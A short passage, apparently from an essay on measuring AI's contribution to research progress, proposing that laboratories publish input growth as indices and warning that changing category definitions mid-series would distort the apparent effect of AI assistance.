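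Growth accounting needs less data than METR saw. A constant multiple cancels out of a growth rate, so a laboratory could publish each input as an index, with 2023 set at 100, without revealing how many chips or researchers it has. Competitors would learn how fast each input was growing but not which ideas caused the speed-up. The laboratory would have to keep its definitions fixed from year to year and revise the whole series when it changed one. If it moved compute for AI agents from "research" to "internal tools" partway through the series, research effort would seem to slow down, and the resulting unexplained progress would look like AI assistance.
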